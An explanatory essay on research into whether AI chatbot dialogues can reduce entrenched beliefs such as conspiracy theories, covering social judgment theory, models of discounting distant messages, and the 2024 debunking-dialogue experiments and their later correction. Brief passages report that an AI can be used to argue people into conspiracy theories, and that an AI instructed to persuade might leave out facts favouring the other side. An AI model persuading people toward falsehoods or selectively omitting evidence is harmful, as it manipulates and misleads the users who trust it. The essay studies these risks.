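# Can AI dialogue change entrenched views without backfire or manipulation?

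## What it means to move an entrenched view

People now discuss politics, health and history with AI chatbots, and psychologists and political scientists have begun to measure how those conversations affect beliefs. Persuasion researchers have long asked whether argument can shift firmly held views or tends to harden them, and these experiments bear on that question.

A woman who is 90% sure that the American government staged the moon landings might spend ten minutes typing with a chatbot that answers her reasons one by one, and afterwards put her confidence at 70%. Before calling this drop a success for the chatbot, a researcher would have to show that the conversation caused it, that the same conversation did not make other people more certain of the belief, and that the chatbot used fair means. One person's ratings before and after cannot establish any of this.

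### What makes a view entrenched

An entrenched view is a belief or attitude that a person holds with high confidence, treats as important, or ties to their identity or group. Any one of these is enough, though they often occur together. A man may be 95% sure that Lee Harvey Oswald did not act alone and go years without thinking about it. A mother may worry constantly that a medicine harmed her child, even though she is quite unsure that it did. A churchgoer may defend a doctrine despite private doubts because giving it up would mean losing the congregation.

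In *Confronting Core Issues*, the political scientists Velez and Liu (2025) treat certainty, importance and extremity (how far a position is from the middle of the scale) as related but distinct features of a strong attitude. Drawing on earlier psychology, they trace importance to a person's self-interest, identification with a group and values. Some false beliefs are especially deeply rooted in group identity. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues studied these theories partly because they have long been tied to religion and ethnicity.

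An AI experiment that recruits people who are very confident in their views has not necessarily recruited people who care about the issue.

### Distance and the three latitudes

Discrepancy is the distance between a message's position and the listener's. If Ana wants a minimum wage of $15 an hour and hears an argument for $20, the discrepancy is $5.

Social judgment theory, which the psychologist Muzafer Sherif and others developed around 1960, describes an attitude as a set of ranges around that preferred point:

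- The latitude of acceptance is the range of positions on an issue that a person finds acceptable. For Ana this might run from $13 to $18.
- The latitude of rejection is the range of positions that a person finds objectionable, perhaps everything below $10 and above $25.
- The latitude of noncommitment is the range of positions that a person neither accepts nor rejects. For Ana, $20 falls here.

Her colleague Ben also wants $15, but he objects to anything outside $14 to $16. The argument for $20 is as far from his position as from hers, but $20 is among the positions he rejects.

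The theory also holds that people misjudge how far a message is from their own view. Judging it to be closer than it is is called assimilation, and judging it to be further away is called contrast. In *Some Needed Concepts in the Study of Social Attitudes*, Sherif used numbered cards to illustrate how personal standards affect judgment. When the cards showed plain numbers, people grouped them in convenient decimal blocks. When the same numbers were presented as clothing prices in dollars, people grouped them according to their income and their sense of what was cheap or expensive. Judgments of statements about social issues show a similar pattern. LaFave and Sherif's *Reference scale and placement of items with the own categories procedure* recounts earlier experiments in which people with opposed stands on the social position of Black Americans judged the same supposedly neutral statements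 differently.

To measure the latitudes, researchers use the own-categories procedure. A participant sorts statements on an issue into piles, from most to least favourable, and decides how many piles to make and how many statements go in each. The researcher then asks which pile is most acceptable, which is most objectionable, and whether any others are acceptable or objectionable. The piles they call neither acceptable nor objectionable make up the latitude of noncommitment. Participants don't have to say how much they care about the issue, a question people tend to answer according to what they think the researcher wants to hear.

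The procedure measures ego-involvement, the theory's term for how much an issue matters to a person's sense of who they are. *Personal Involvement, Social Judgment, and Action* (Sherif, Kelly and colleagues, 1973) describes how Gian Sarup tried it on Indian students in the United States, using 50 statements about India. Ten committed nationalists sorted the statements into 3.0 piles on average and rejected 30.3 of them. Ten students who were also favourable to India but took no part in Indian affairs made 4.6 piles and rejected only 14.9. Sarup then tested 67 more students and classed them as highly involved if they rejected more statements than they accepted and left open combined. The 27 who met that rule again made fewer piles, but they were no more favourable to India than the other 40, so asking students only how they felt about their country would have missed the difference.

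A person can be highly involved in an issue without having a settled position. Sherif and colleagues recount that during the 1966 Senate campaign in Texas, many Democrats were lukewarm or undecided about both candidates. Those who were still politically active rejected nearly as many positions as committed partisans did, while the inactive ones rejected few and left most open. Of these undecided voters, only the inactive ones look easy to persuade.

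### Facts, values and two kinds of recoil

Writers on persuasion often use "boomerang" and "backfire" interchangeably, but it helps to distinguish them. A boomerang is a shift in attitude away from the position a message argues for. *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (Guess and Coppock, 2018) traces the term to a 1944 election study, which reported that a few voters moved the opposite way out of resentment at what they had read or heard. The backfire effect is narrower and occurs when correcting a false claim increases belief in it.

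Suppose a man believes that crime rose last year and wants longer prison sentences. A campaigner for shorter sentences shows him police figures in which crime fell. If he becomes surer that crime rose, the correction has backfired. If he accepts the figures but now wants even longer sentences, his factual belief has improved but his policy attitude has boomeranged. If he accepts the figures and his policy preference stays the same, there is neither a backfire nor a boomerang. Guess and Coppock allowed for these possibilities in experiments that showed people graphs about gun laws and gun deaths, then recorded what they believed separately from which laws they wanted.

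In a dispute about facts, evidence such as police figures, photographs or court records can in principle show which way a person should change their mind, and "correction" is a fair name for moving them that way. Policy preferences also depend on how much weight a person gives to safety, liberty, fairness or cost. Two people can agree on every figure and still disagree about sentencing without either being mistaken. An AI system that changes someone's policy preference has therefore persuaded them, but has not necessarily corrected an error.

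Even on a factual topic, beliefs need checking case by case. In one well-known test of AI against conspiracy theories, 1.2% of the people recruited named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's secret programme of mind-control experiments. Talking them out of it would have made their beliefs less accurate.

### How an AI dialogue experiment runs

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) studied what this field calls a debunking dialogue, a conversation in which an AI system argues against a false belief using evidence fitted to the person's own reasons. Many later tests are modeled on this one.

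1. Participants described a conspiracy theory they found credible and wrote down the evidence that had led them to it.
2. An AI model, GPT-4 Turbo, condensed the description into one sentence. Participants rated their confidence in that sentence from 0 (definitely false) through 50 (uncertain) to 100 (definitely true). A separate question asked how important the theory was to their understanding of the world.
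3. A random draw sent about 60% of them to a debunking dialogue. The other 40% talked with the same AI about the American medical system, firefighters, or whether cats are better than dogs.
4. In the debunking dialogue the AI received the person's written reasons and rating, together with an instruction to persuade them out of the belief. The exchange ran for three rounds and took 8.4 minutes on average. Participants knew that they were talking to an AI.
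5. Everyone rated the same sentence again.
6. In the first of the two main experiments, the researchers came back after 10 days and again after two months for further ratings.

People's ratings drift for many reasons: they read the scale differently the second time, grow tired, or have second thoughts after explaining their view in writing. Because people are randomly assigned to the debunking dialogue or a comparison group, this drift should be about equal in both groups. Subtracting the comparison group's average change from the dialogue group's removes the drift and gives the treatment effect.

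An invented example with ten people shows the arithmetic. The woman from the opening is person 1 in the dialogue group.

| Person | Dialogue group | Change | Comparison group | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 → 70 | −20 | 90 → 84 | −6 |
| 2 | 85 → 55 | −30 | 85 → 85 | 0 |
| 3 | 80 → 80 | 0 | 80 → 72 | −8 |
| 4 | 75 → 45 | −30 | 75 → 80 | +5 |
| 5 | 70 → 75 | +5 | 70 → 69 | −1 |
| **Average** | **80 → 65** | **−15** | **80 → 78** | **−2** |

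The treatment effect is −15 − (−2) = −13 points. With only ten people, chance could easily produce a gap of that size, which is why real studies have hundreds or thousands of participants.

Person 5 in the dialogue group ended up 5 points surer of the false claim. This doesn't show that the dialogue backfired, because person 4 in the comparison group rose by the same amount after a chat about cats and dogs. To know what the dialogue did to person 5, a researcher would need the rating that person would have given without it, and nobody can observe the same person both with and without the conversation. Guess and Coppock point out that if a group's average effect is away from the evidence, and the estimate is precise enough, some people in the group must have moved that way. An average effect toward the evidence doesn't rule out that some people moved away from it. Researchers can look for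 such movement by computing the average separately for the people most likely to show it, such as those who disagreed most at the start. They can also compare how widely the ratings spread in each group, although a wider spread may only mean that some people moved a long way and others a little.

Figures from outside an experiment need even more care. The public can try the debunking chatbot on a website. In *Debunkbot Analysis*, Dollman (2025) found that 61% of the users he analysed finished less certain of their theory, 23% did not change and 17% finished more certain. But the site had no comparison group, its visitors chose to come, and some were probably trolling. The rating slider also started at 50, so anyone who clicked straight through was recorded as uncertain both times. These percentages therefore can't be treated as rates of success or backfire.

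The meaning of an effect depends on the comparison group. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) compared AI dialogues about election fraud with an unrelated dialogue and with a bare statement that the claim was wrong. The second comparison shows what a tailored conversation adds to simply being told the claim is wrong. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) recruited people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and had the AI argue for it with some and against it with others. They left out a neutral conversation because people in earlier control groups had hardly changed their views. That design works for comparing persuasion in the two directions, but it is less informative about entrenched views because the participants started out undecided.

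Someone who starts at the top of a rating scale cannot go higher, so the scale will show no change if an argument makes that person more stubborn. Velez and Liu built new measures of attitude for this reason. Ordinary scales are worst at detecting backfire in the most committed people, who seem most likely to show it.

Results also depend on who counts as a believer. Costello, Pennycook and Rand dropped people who described no real conspiracy theory, who rated their belief below 50, or whose theory the AI had summarised wrongly. In 2026 *Science* attached an expression of concern to the paper. Phelan writes in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the screening rules in the manuscript did not match those in the published analysis, and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. That September the researchers released a corrected archive, *Data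 from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, with 748 people in the first experiment and 1,346 in the second. They report that the corrected results match the originals in direction, statistical significance and substantive size.

### Where the disagreement lies

The research offers three views of what AI dialogue can do. Social judgment theory predicts that a message too far from what a listener will accept fails and may move the listener further from its position, which would make firm believers the worst audience for a chatbot that contradicts them. Costello, Pennycook and Rand argue that believers mostly haven't seen counterevidence good enough to answer their own reasons, and that an AI system can supply it. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues argue that an AI that can talk people out of falsehoods can use the same skill to talk them into falsehoods, unless someone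 constrains it to tell the truth.

Some of these disputes are about evidence. The first two views disagree about how often corrections backfire and whether people move less as the discrepancy grows. The second and third disagree about how much protection the truth of a claim gives, and both depend on whether changes last and whether they appear outside paid online studies. Whether the method is fair is a different kind of question, because a belief rating can fall from 90 to 70 whether the chatbot cited real records or invented them. The answer depends on what counts as manipulation. Manipulation is roughly influence that bypasses reasons a person can inspect and reject, though philosophers dispute the exact definition.

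## The view that distant messages fail

In the 1940s and 1950s, researchers who tried to change people's attitudes with speeches and pamphlets got inconsistent results. Some audiences moved toward the speaker's position, some stayed where they were, and some moved the other way. Muzafer Sherif and the Yale psychologist Carl Hovland thought the distance between the message and the positions a listener would accept could explain all three outcomes. They set out the theory in *Social Judgment* in 1961, and Muzafer Sherif, Carolyn Sherif and Roger Nebergall developed it in *Attitude and Attitude Change* in 1965.

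### From lifted weights to opinions

The theory grew out of experiments on how people judge physical objects. Sherif, Taub and Hovland, in *Assimilation and contrast effects of anchoring stimuli on judgments*, had six male students lift hidden weights of 55 to 141 grams and rate each from 1 (lightest) to 6 (heaviest). At first the students used the six ratings about equally. The experimenters then had them lift an anchor weight before each judgment and told them to treat it as a 6.

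When the anchor weighed 141 grams, the same as the heaviest weight in the set, the students rated the set as heavier than before. This shift toward the anchor is called assimilation. When the anchor was much heavier, up to 347 grams, they gave the same weights mostly low ratings, a shift away from the anchor called contrast. Each student made 3,000 judgments, and all six showed the pattern with only minor variations. Two smaller experiments with anchors lighter than the set produced the same effects in the opposite direction.

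Sherif and Hovland proposed that people judge opinions in much the same way, using their own position as the anchor. Sherif and colleagues imagined someone who expects peaceful atomic power within five years and hears that experts think it will take at least ten. That person might raise the estimate to six or seven years. They suggested that in other conditions a person would reject the message and hold the original view more firmly.

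The comparison with weights is limited because a student who rates a weight as 3 instead of 5 has not been asked to give anything up. To explain persuasion, the theory also has to assume that people resist a message because it seems far from their own view.

### From anchor to attitude change

Ana, who wants a minimum wage of $15, accepts $13 to $18 and rejects anything above $25. According to the theory, her response to a campaigner goes through four steps:

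1. Her own preference of $15 serves as the anchor.
2. She places the campaigner's figure in one of her latitudes. A proposal for $17 falls in the latitude of acceptance, $22 in the latitude of noncommitment and $30 in the latitude of rejection.
3. She misjudges the distance. The $17 proposal seems nearly the same as her own view (assimilation), while the $30 proposal seems even more extreme than it is (contrast).
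4. Her attitude changes, or fails to. She drifts toward $17 easily but has little distance to cover. The $22 proposal could move her further. The $30 proposal irritates her, and she may end up less willing to compromise than before.

Sherif, in *On the Relevance of Social Psychology*, drew the fourth step as a curve. Attitude change first grows with the discrepancy. Once the message enters the latitude of rejection, attitude change falls to zero and then becomes negative, meaning that the listener moves away from the message. For someone with a wide latitude of rejection and a narrow latitude of noncommitment, the curve is lower throughout and turns down sooner.

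This is why Sherif preferred to measure discrepancy from the edge of what a person accepts. By that measure, a $20 proposal is $2 away for Ana and $4 away for her colleague Ben, who also wants $15 but accepts nothing above $16.

### Why involvement widens the latitude of rejection

High involvement makes criticism personal. *Some Needed Concepts in the Study of Social Attitudes* gives the example of a man who says that he is a Baptist, not that he prefers a certain church because he formed a good opinion of it. A rude remark about the church hurts him. Someone in that position has reason to reject even mild criticism, because a small concession seems disloyal.

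Group membership adds to the pressure. Sherif argued that groups allow their members the least leeway on matters of loyalty and survival, and react quickly to small deviations there. A member who concedes an outsider's point therefore risks losing standing among friends as well as losing the argument.

Sherif and his collaborators looked for this pattern among 406 students at three universities in the month before the 1956 presidential election. The students read nine statements, ranging from the claim that a Republican victory was absolutely essential to the same claim about a Democratic one. They marked which they accepted and which they found objectionable. Most students with strongly partisan positions rejected more statements than they accepted, while moderates showed no clear tendency either way. A difference this large between the two groups would arise by chance less than one time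 in a thousand.

That study measured tolerance, but Sherif and colleagues also describe an experiment by Bennett Tittler that measured persuasion. Tittler gave 255 psychology students short messages on four topics. Two concerned sex roles, which earlier students had ranked as important to them. The other two concerned the merits of the German general Paul von Hindenburg and the prospects of an unknown comedian named O'Keefe. Every message opposed the student's view but was only moderately far from it. About half the students read messages on unrelated subjects instead, so that Tittler could see how many would change their answers anyway.

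With those changes subtracted, the messages moved 22% to 25% of students on the sex-role topics and 45% to 50% on Hindenburg and O'Keefe. The same people were about half as likely to be moved on the topics that mattered to them. Some of the difference may have arisen because students who knew little about Hindenburg could learn something from a short text. Sherif and colleagues accept that "learning" may be a better word than "attitude change" for what happened there.

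### The classic experiments on distance

Oklahoma in the 1950s was a good place to study resistance to persuasion. Jackman and Sherif's *Group processes and communication on the Prohibition Issue* describes it as the only American state that still completely banned making and selling spirits. Five attempts to repeal the ban had failed since 1907.

Hovland, O. J. Harvey and Sherif used the issue in an experiment published in 1957. They recruited committed supporters of the ban from groups such as the Woman's Christian Temperance Union and the Salvation Army, along with opponents and students with more moderate views. They measured the participants' latitudes, then presented messages that took different stands. Moderates and people with extreme views judged the same moderate message differently, as the theory predicts. Nemecek (1985), in *The Effect of Disconfirmation and Discrepancy on Attitude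 Change*, reports that opinions changed most when the message was moderately far from the listener's view and very little when it was close or very distant.

The prohibition study had a weakness that affects every conclusion later researchers drew from it. Unlike the people whose views were close to a message, many of those whose views were far from it belonged to organisations that existed to defend their position. They could have resisted the message because of that distance, their commitment or the influence of the people around them.

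In 1960, Philip Zimbardo found no sign of this downturn over the range of disagreement he tested. He led college students to believe that a close friend disagreed with them, and the students changed their opinions most when the supposed disagreement was greatest.

In *Communicator credibility and communication discrepancy as determinants of opinion change* (1963), Aronson, Turner and Carlsmith tried to reconcile the two findings using the theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that conflicting ideas make people uncomfortable and that people try to reduce the conflict. Someone who hears a trusted source disagree can change their own mind, try to change the source's mind, look for support from others, or dismiss the source. A student reading a text alone in a laboratory can't argue back or consult friends, so they can only change their mind or dismiss the source. If the source is beyond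 criticism, the student has to change their mind, and changes it more as the disagreement grows. If the source is only fairly credible, a very large disagreement makes dismissing the source easier than changing their mind.

In their experiment, students rated pieces of poetry and then read a more favourable opinion of a poem they had disliked. Some believed the opinion came from the poet T. S. Eliot, and others believed it came from a student at a teachers' college. According to Nemecek's summary, opinion change with the highly credible source rose between small and moderate discrepancies and did not fall significantly at large ones, while with the less credible source it rose and then fell.

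Stephen Bochner and Chester Insko suspected that even the large discrepancies in this work had not been large enough. In 1966 they gave students messages recommending between zero and eight hours of sleep a night, and attributed them to either a Nobel Prize-winning physiologist or a YMCA director. They expected that as the recommended hours decreased, change would rise and then fall for both sources. For the physiologist, however, change rose in nearly a straight line. It dropped sharply when the physiologist recommended no sleep, but Nemecek notes that this drop did not appear to be statistically significant.

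These experiments support a limited version of the theory. Distance can reduce persuasion, especially when listeners have a ready reason to dismiss the source, but with a trusted source, the decline can start only at positions that almost nobody holds. The experiments also used topics with little connection to identity, such as a poem or a bedtime, so the results may understate how committed believers resist.

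Nemecek tested surprise as another explanation. A message far from a student's own view is often also far from what the student expected the speaker to say. If *m* is the position in the message, *a* the student's own position and *e* the position the student expected to hear, discrepancy is *m* − *a* and surprise is *m* − *e*. Changing the message changes both, so Nemecek's experiment with 183 students at a small liberal arts college also varied the source, which allowed each quantity to change while the other stayed nearly constant. Discrepancy still had its own effect, contrary to his hypothesis.

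### The arithmetic of discounting

A simple model shows what has to happen for distant messages to fail. In the averaging model, which the psychologist Norman Anderson developed, a person's new view is a weighted average of the old view and the position in the message. Huang (2020), in *The Role of Psychological Discrepancy in Belief Change*, sets out the algebra. Let the old view be *s₀*, with a weight of 1, and let the message argue for position *s*, with weight *w*. The new view *R* is then:

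R = (s₀ + w × s) / (1 + w)

Subtracting the old view from both sides gives the amount of change. With *D* for the discrepancy, *s* − *s₀*:

change = D × w / (1 + w)

The weight reflects how much the message matters to the listener, for example because it is relevant or informative. If *w* is 0.5, the listener always moves a third of the way toward the message. Doubling the distance doubles the change, so a persuader does best by asking for as much as possible. Zimbardo's students behaved roughly like this.

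Now suppose that the listener gives a message less weight the further away it is. One way to write this is *w* = exp(−*D*/30), which starts at 1 when there is no disagreement and shrinks steadily toward zero. The number 30 is arbitrary and sets how quickly the weight falls. On a 100-point scale the two assumptions give these results:

| Discrepancy | Change if w is always 0.5 | Weight if w = exp(−D/30) | Change with that weight |
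|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.7 | 0.51 | 6.8 |
| 40 | 13.3 | 0.26 | 8.3 |
| 80 | 26.7 | 0.07 | 5.2 |

When the listener gives less weight to more distant messages, change peaks at a discrepancy of about 38 points. Beyond that, the lost weight more than offsets the extra distance, so a more distant message changes the listener's view less.

The weight given to a distant message gets very small but stays positive, so the new view always lies between the old view and the message. Discounting alone can therefore explain why a distant message fails, but it can't explain a boomerang, in which the view moves away from the message.

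Contrast doesn't by itself explain why distant messages would fail either. If a listener thinks a message is 60 points away when it is really 40, and gives it a constant weight of 0.5, the model predicts a change of 20 points instead of 13.3. Overestimating the distance increases the predicted change unless the listener also gives the message less weight.

A boomerang effect requires something that pulls the believer away from the message. People faced with an extreme message may supply this themselves by thinking up arguments against it. Suppose a believer at 90 hears a message arguing for 10, which has a weight of 0.07, and responds with counterarguments for 100. If the counterarguments have a weight of 1, the average is about 92, and the believer has become more certain. If they have a weight of 0.5, the average is slightly below 90. So even a believer who argues back vigorously won't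 necessarily become more certain.

Researchers have proposed several versions of the discounting rule. Michel Laroche's, from 1977, is change = *D* × exp(−γ*D*), where *D* is the discrepancy, measured from 0 to 1. The value of γ depends on the credibility of the source and the listener's involvement. When γ is zero, change rises in a straight line with discrepancy. When γ is above 1, change peaks at a discrepancy of 1/γ and then falls. One formula can therefore produce both the straight line and the hump that earlier experimenters had found.

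Edward Fink, Stan Kaplowitz and Connie Bauer argued in 1983 that the discount depends on how large a disagreement feels. In a later form of their model, this felt distance is the discrepancy divided by the range of positions the person has in mind. Huang gives the example of someone who thinks $20 is a suitable donation, considers anything from $10 to $50 possible, and is asked for $100. The gap of $80 is twice the width of that range. If the person first hears that other donors have given between $10 and $500, the same gap is only about a sixth of the new range, and the request should meet less resistance. Fink and colleagues found support for this in an experiment on tuition fees, where a proposed 15% increase seemed less extreme to students who had first read a proposal for 50%.

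Huang tested whether people discount distant messages or misperceive them. He compared four models using data from 448 online workers, who read a message arguing for a short, moderate or long prison sentence. He also varied the longest sentence they had in mind. The model in which people simply give a message less weight the more distant it feels fitted the results best, ahead of models in which they also misjudge its position. This supports social judgment theory's prediction that persuasion falls off for distant messages, but counts against the explanation that contrast makes those messages seem even more distant than they are.

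### What the theory predicts for a chatbot

This theory suggests that a debunking dialogue is a poor approach. Suppose the woman who is 90% sure that the moon landings were staged sees doubting official accounts as part of who she is. A chatbot that argues the landings were real is defending a position near 0%. That position should fall in her latitude of rejection, and she should think the chatbot more hostile than it is. She would barely change her mind at best, and might become more certain.

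Her view of the chatbot matters too. Sherif and colleagues report a study in which H. Lewis Rodgers asked politically active students to rate the credibility of ten well-known politicians. Members of Students for a Democratic Society, a left-wing group deeply involved in opposing the Vietnam War, typically found only two of the ten credible on the war. If the woman thinks of a chatbot as the product of a large company with friends in government, she can dismiss it as easily as those students dismissed most politicians. It may have some of Eliot's advantage if she considers it a neutral, very knowledgeable source.

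The usual advice is to persuade people in small steps. A First Look, a teaching guide to communication theory, recommends aiming messages at the edge of what the audience accepts or has no firm view on, and persuading gradually. A chatbot following this advice might begin by claiming that the Apollo rockets left the Earth, which many people who doubt the landings could accept. It might then discuss how observers outside the United States followed the flights, and turn to the landings only at the end.

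The worked curve shows why this could help. Suppose the chatbot has three rounds, and each starts from the view the woman held at the end of the previous one. If it argues for zero every time, her view moves from 90 to about 86, then 81, then 76 under the formula. If it always argues for a position 40 points below her current one, she drops by 8.3 points a round and finishes at about 65. This advantage depends entirely on the assumption that weight falls quickly with distance. With a constant weight of 0.5, arguing for zero would take her to about 27, while arguing for a position 40 points below hers each time would leave her at 50.

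The example also treats her degree of certainty as a position on an issue. Sherif and Hovland's participants chose among positions such as a total or partial ban, but it is less clear what it would mean for someone to find "60% likely" acceptable and "30% likely" objectionable. A researcher who wants to apply the theory to debunking has to measure the boundaries between acceptable and objectionable levels of certainty, because they can't be inferred from a rating of 90.

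Another difference from the early experiments is that a person can argue with a chatbot and get a reply, whereas Aronson and colleagues assumed that their readers could not answer the source. The person might use the conversation to rehearse counterarguments, or the chatbot might answer the objections that would otherwise have led them to dismiss it. The theory gives little basis for predicting which is more likely, but recent AI experiments on the size of disagreements offer a more direct test.

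Sherif himself doubted that messages of any kind could do much where groups were in open conflict. In field experiments, he and his colleagues set groups against each other in competitions that only one side could win. Members then scorned accurate information about the other group, even when it came from neutral outsiders. Hostility fell after the experimenters gave both groups a series of urgent goals that neither could reach alone. If such a conflict is the main reason people hold an entrenched view, a chatbot that supplies better information does not remove that reason.

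### Objections and replies

Much of the early evidence did not separate involvement from group membership. The researchers found highly involved people through temperance groups, party organisations and activist meetings. Members of such groups may know more about the issue, hear the same arguments every week and expect to have to justify their views to friends. Any of these could explain why they reject so many positions, even if the issue is not part of their identity.

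Defenders can cite comparisons that avoid some of the problem. Tittler compared the same students across topics, so differences between groups of people can't explain why they changed less on sex roles. Gian Sarup's study of Indian students found that people who were equally favourable to their country still differed in what they rejected. Sherif also saw group ties as part of what makes a person involved in an issue, so separating the two completely would remove something the theory is meant to explain. His account of involvement is reasonable, but it makes it hard to tell whether a person resists a chatbot because of their self-image or their social circle.

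Counting the statements a person rejects can make people with extreme views seem less tolerant than others when they are not. Markley, in *Latitude of Rejection*, imagined three people with the same tolerance judging nine statements arranged from one extreme to the other. All three accept statements within one step of their own view, are unsure about those two or three steps away, and reject the rest. The person at the end of the scale rejects five statements, someone two steps in from the end rejects three, and someone in the middle rejects two. The person at the end rejects the most only because all the other statements lie on one side.

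This undermines the comparison of partisans and moderates in the 1956 election study, which used a nine-statement scale. Markley concluded that researchers should use the scale to compare only people with the same position, and suggested the own-categories procedure as a possible alternative for other comparisons. Sarup used that procedure, so the objection applies less to his results.

Even so, the size of the latitude of rejection doesn't always track involvement. In Rodgers's study, left-wing students rejected more statements about whether the loss of American gold reserves threatened the economy than a conservative group did, so by that measure they were more involved. But the conservatives spent time discussing the gold question, and they saw a larger gap between themselves and politicians they distrusted (4.8 centimetres on a 9-centimetre scale, against 2.3 for the left-wing students).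 Sherif and colleagues treat the conservatives as the more involved group, which fits the theory's prediction about contrast but not its measure of involvement.

The boundaries between latitudes are also uncertain because they depend partly on which statements a researcher offers. A First Look notes that Sherif was unclear about how people judge messages in the latitude of noncommitment, even though persuaders are supposed to aim there. A defender of the theory can always explain a message's success or failure afterward by saying that it fell short of the latitude of rejection or went too far. Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring each person's latitudes and predicting the result before presenting the message. The 1956 researchers did measure latitudes in a separate first session, but many discrepancy experiments recorded only a person's preferred position.

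Sherif acknowledged that studies of discrepancy had produced contradictory results, but argued that they make sense given differences in how involving the topic was, who was speaking, how clear the message was and how many answers participants could choose from. This is plausible, and research on credibility supports some of it. But a theory with so many conditions can fit almost any result unless its supporters predict which conditions will produce which curve.

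The theory's most striking prediction is that distant messages boomerang, driving people away. This is the weakest part of the case, and the early evidence for it was thin. In *Some Needed Concepts*, Sherif wrote only that he suspected contrast might help explain boomerangs that other researchers had reported. Tittler found none, but his messages were only moderately distant, and Sherif and colleagues say they had not expected any. Supporters of the theory can fairly reply that a proper test needs an issue people care about deeply and a message they find objectionable, which laboratory studies of poetry and sleep did not provide. Modern studies of the backfire effect come closer to those conditions.

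The prediction that persuasion weakens with distance doesn't depend on boomerangs. In the worked curve, a message 80 points away achieves less than one 40 points away, although nobody moves in the wrong direction. Chatbot designers need to know whether distant arguments merely lose force or provoke a boomerang, because in the first case a blunt correction wastes an opportunity but does no harm, while in the second it leaves the believer worse off than silence would.

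## The view that good evidence moves committed believers

In a 2024 paper, Costello, Pennycook and Rand gave a different explanation for why corrections so often fail. They argued that people who believe conspiracy theories do respond to evidence, but that hardly anyone offers them evidence about the particular things that convinced them.

Many psychologists had thought that people adopt conspiracy theories to satisfy a need, such as a wish for certainty or control, and hold on to them partly out of loyalty to a group. On this view, someone who wants a theory to be true can ignore or explain away evidence against it, so a better argument should make little difference.

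### Why a generic correction can miss

Committed believers often know more about their theory than the people who argue with them. A sceptic who has never heard of a particular photograph or witness can't explain what is wrong with it, and so loses the argument. Leaflets and fact-checks also have a problem, because they answer a theory in general terms, while two people may believe it for quite different reasons.

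Rabb and colleagues found how varied these reasons are by asking Americans to explain their belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories. 112 people wrote about the "Great Replacement", the theory that Jews are plotting to replace white Christians. Only one supporting claim came from more than twenty people, and 60% of the claims came from one person each. A leaflet rebutting the most popular arguments would have left most of the claims unanswered.

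A small invented calculation shows why this matters. Suppose the woman who thinks the moon landings were staged began with no opinion, at 50%. She then noticed that the flag seems to wave in the footage and that the photographs show no stars. She considers each of these three times as likely if the landings were staged as if they were real. Her odds started at 1 to 1, and each reason multiplies them by 3:

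1 × 3 × 3 = 9

Odds of 9 to 1 equal a probability of 90%. A leaflet about radiation in space doesn't address any of her doubts, so she stays at 90%. A chatbot that has read her reasons can tell her that a horizontal rod held out the top of the flag. If she accepts this, the flag no longer favours either side, so its factor of 3 becomes 1 and her odds fall to 3 to 1, or 75%. If she also accepts that cameras set for a brightly lit surface don't pick up stars, she is back at 50%. Lowering her confidence further would take positive evidence that the landings happened.

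This way of combining evidence is called Bayesian updating. The calculation does not include the distance between her view and the chatbot's, whereas social judgment theory predicts that she will discount an explanation from someone so far from her position. The calculation also assumes that she is willing to consider the explanation, which the sceptical psychologists doubted.

Costello and colleagues thought a large language model could deal with both practical problems. It has been trained on information about almost any theory a person might name, and it can reply to whatever reasons that person gives.

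### The 2024 experiments

Costello and colleagues ran their first experiment over four days in January 2024. They recruited Americans through CloudResearch Connect, a panel of people who take surveys for money, and matched them to the census on age, gender, race and ethnicity. Of the 1,055 who finished the opening questions, 72% passed the screening.

The researchers instructed GPT-4 Turbo to "very effectively persuade" each person and to use simple language. It had no internet search, so it relied on what it had learned in training. Its replies were often hundreds of words long.

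In the results as first published, the debunking dialogue lowered belief by 16.8 points more than the unrelated chat did (95% confidence interval 13.8 to 19.7). After the dialogue, 27.4% of participants rated their theory below 50, compared with 2.4% of the comparison group.

Participants in this experiment had rated 15 well-known conspiracy theories before naming their own, and the researchers worried that the list had suggested answers to them. They left it out of the second experiment, which 2,286 people completed. They also disabled pasting to stop participants from pasting in answers written by another chatbot. The published effect was 12.3 points (10.1 to 14.7). The effect was 11.0 points in a smaller study using Lucid, a supplier of survey respondents who tend to pay less attention.

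The dialogues also worked on current political subjects, lowering belief in fraud in the 2020 presidential election by 10.6 points and belief in theories about COVID-19 by 11.8 points. The effect was smaller but still measurable among people who considered their theory extremely important.

The paper also gives its two main effects as 1.15 and 0.79 standard deviations, and mentions an average of 0.16 for earlier attempts to counter conspiracy theories. That comparison makes the chatbot look better than it should. A standard deviation measures how spread out people's ratings are, and the researchers had narrowed that spread by excluding everyone who started below 50. Dividing a change by a smaller spread gives a larger number. Many of the earlier attempts also had other aims, such as making people more resistant to conspiracy theories in general. The change in points is easier to interpret.

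The effect in the first experiment had not faded significantly after 10 days or two months. About 14% of participants didn't complete the follow-up. If all of them had returned to their original belief, the effect would still have been 12.7 points.

The first experiment also tested whether the dialogue affected theories that the chatbot had not discussed. Average belief in the 15 listed theories fell by 3.1 points after the debunking dialogue and rose by 1.6 after the unrelated chat. Many participants had never believed most of the 15, so their average belief could not fall much. For the theories that a participant did believe, the drop was 9.4 points after the debunking dialogue and 3.3 after the unrelated chat. In the second experiment, the dialogue made people more willing to unfollow social media accounts that promoted their theory and to argue with or ignore others who believed it. It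 did not clearly change their willingness to join a protest in support of the theory, which few had wanted to do. The experiment measured only stated intentions, not what participants later did.

The researchers hired a professional fact-checker to examine 128 of the AI's claims, taken from typical conversations about 11 types of theory. The fact-checker rated 127 as true and one as misleading. This suggests that the AI rarely invented evidence, although the check covered only a handful of the conversations. Checking claims one at a time also can't show whether the AI left out facts that favoured the participant's side, which an AI instructed to persuade might well do.

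### The correction to the paper

The expression of concern that *Science* published in June 2026 covered the screening and coding errors that Phelan described, as well as some published values that were hard to reproduce from the public data. According to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the researchers had reported the problems to the journal themselves a month earlier.

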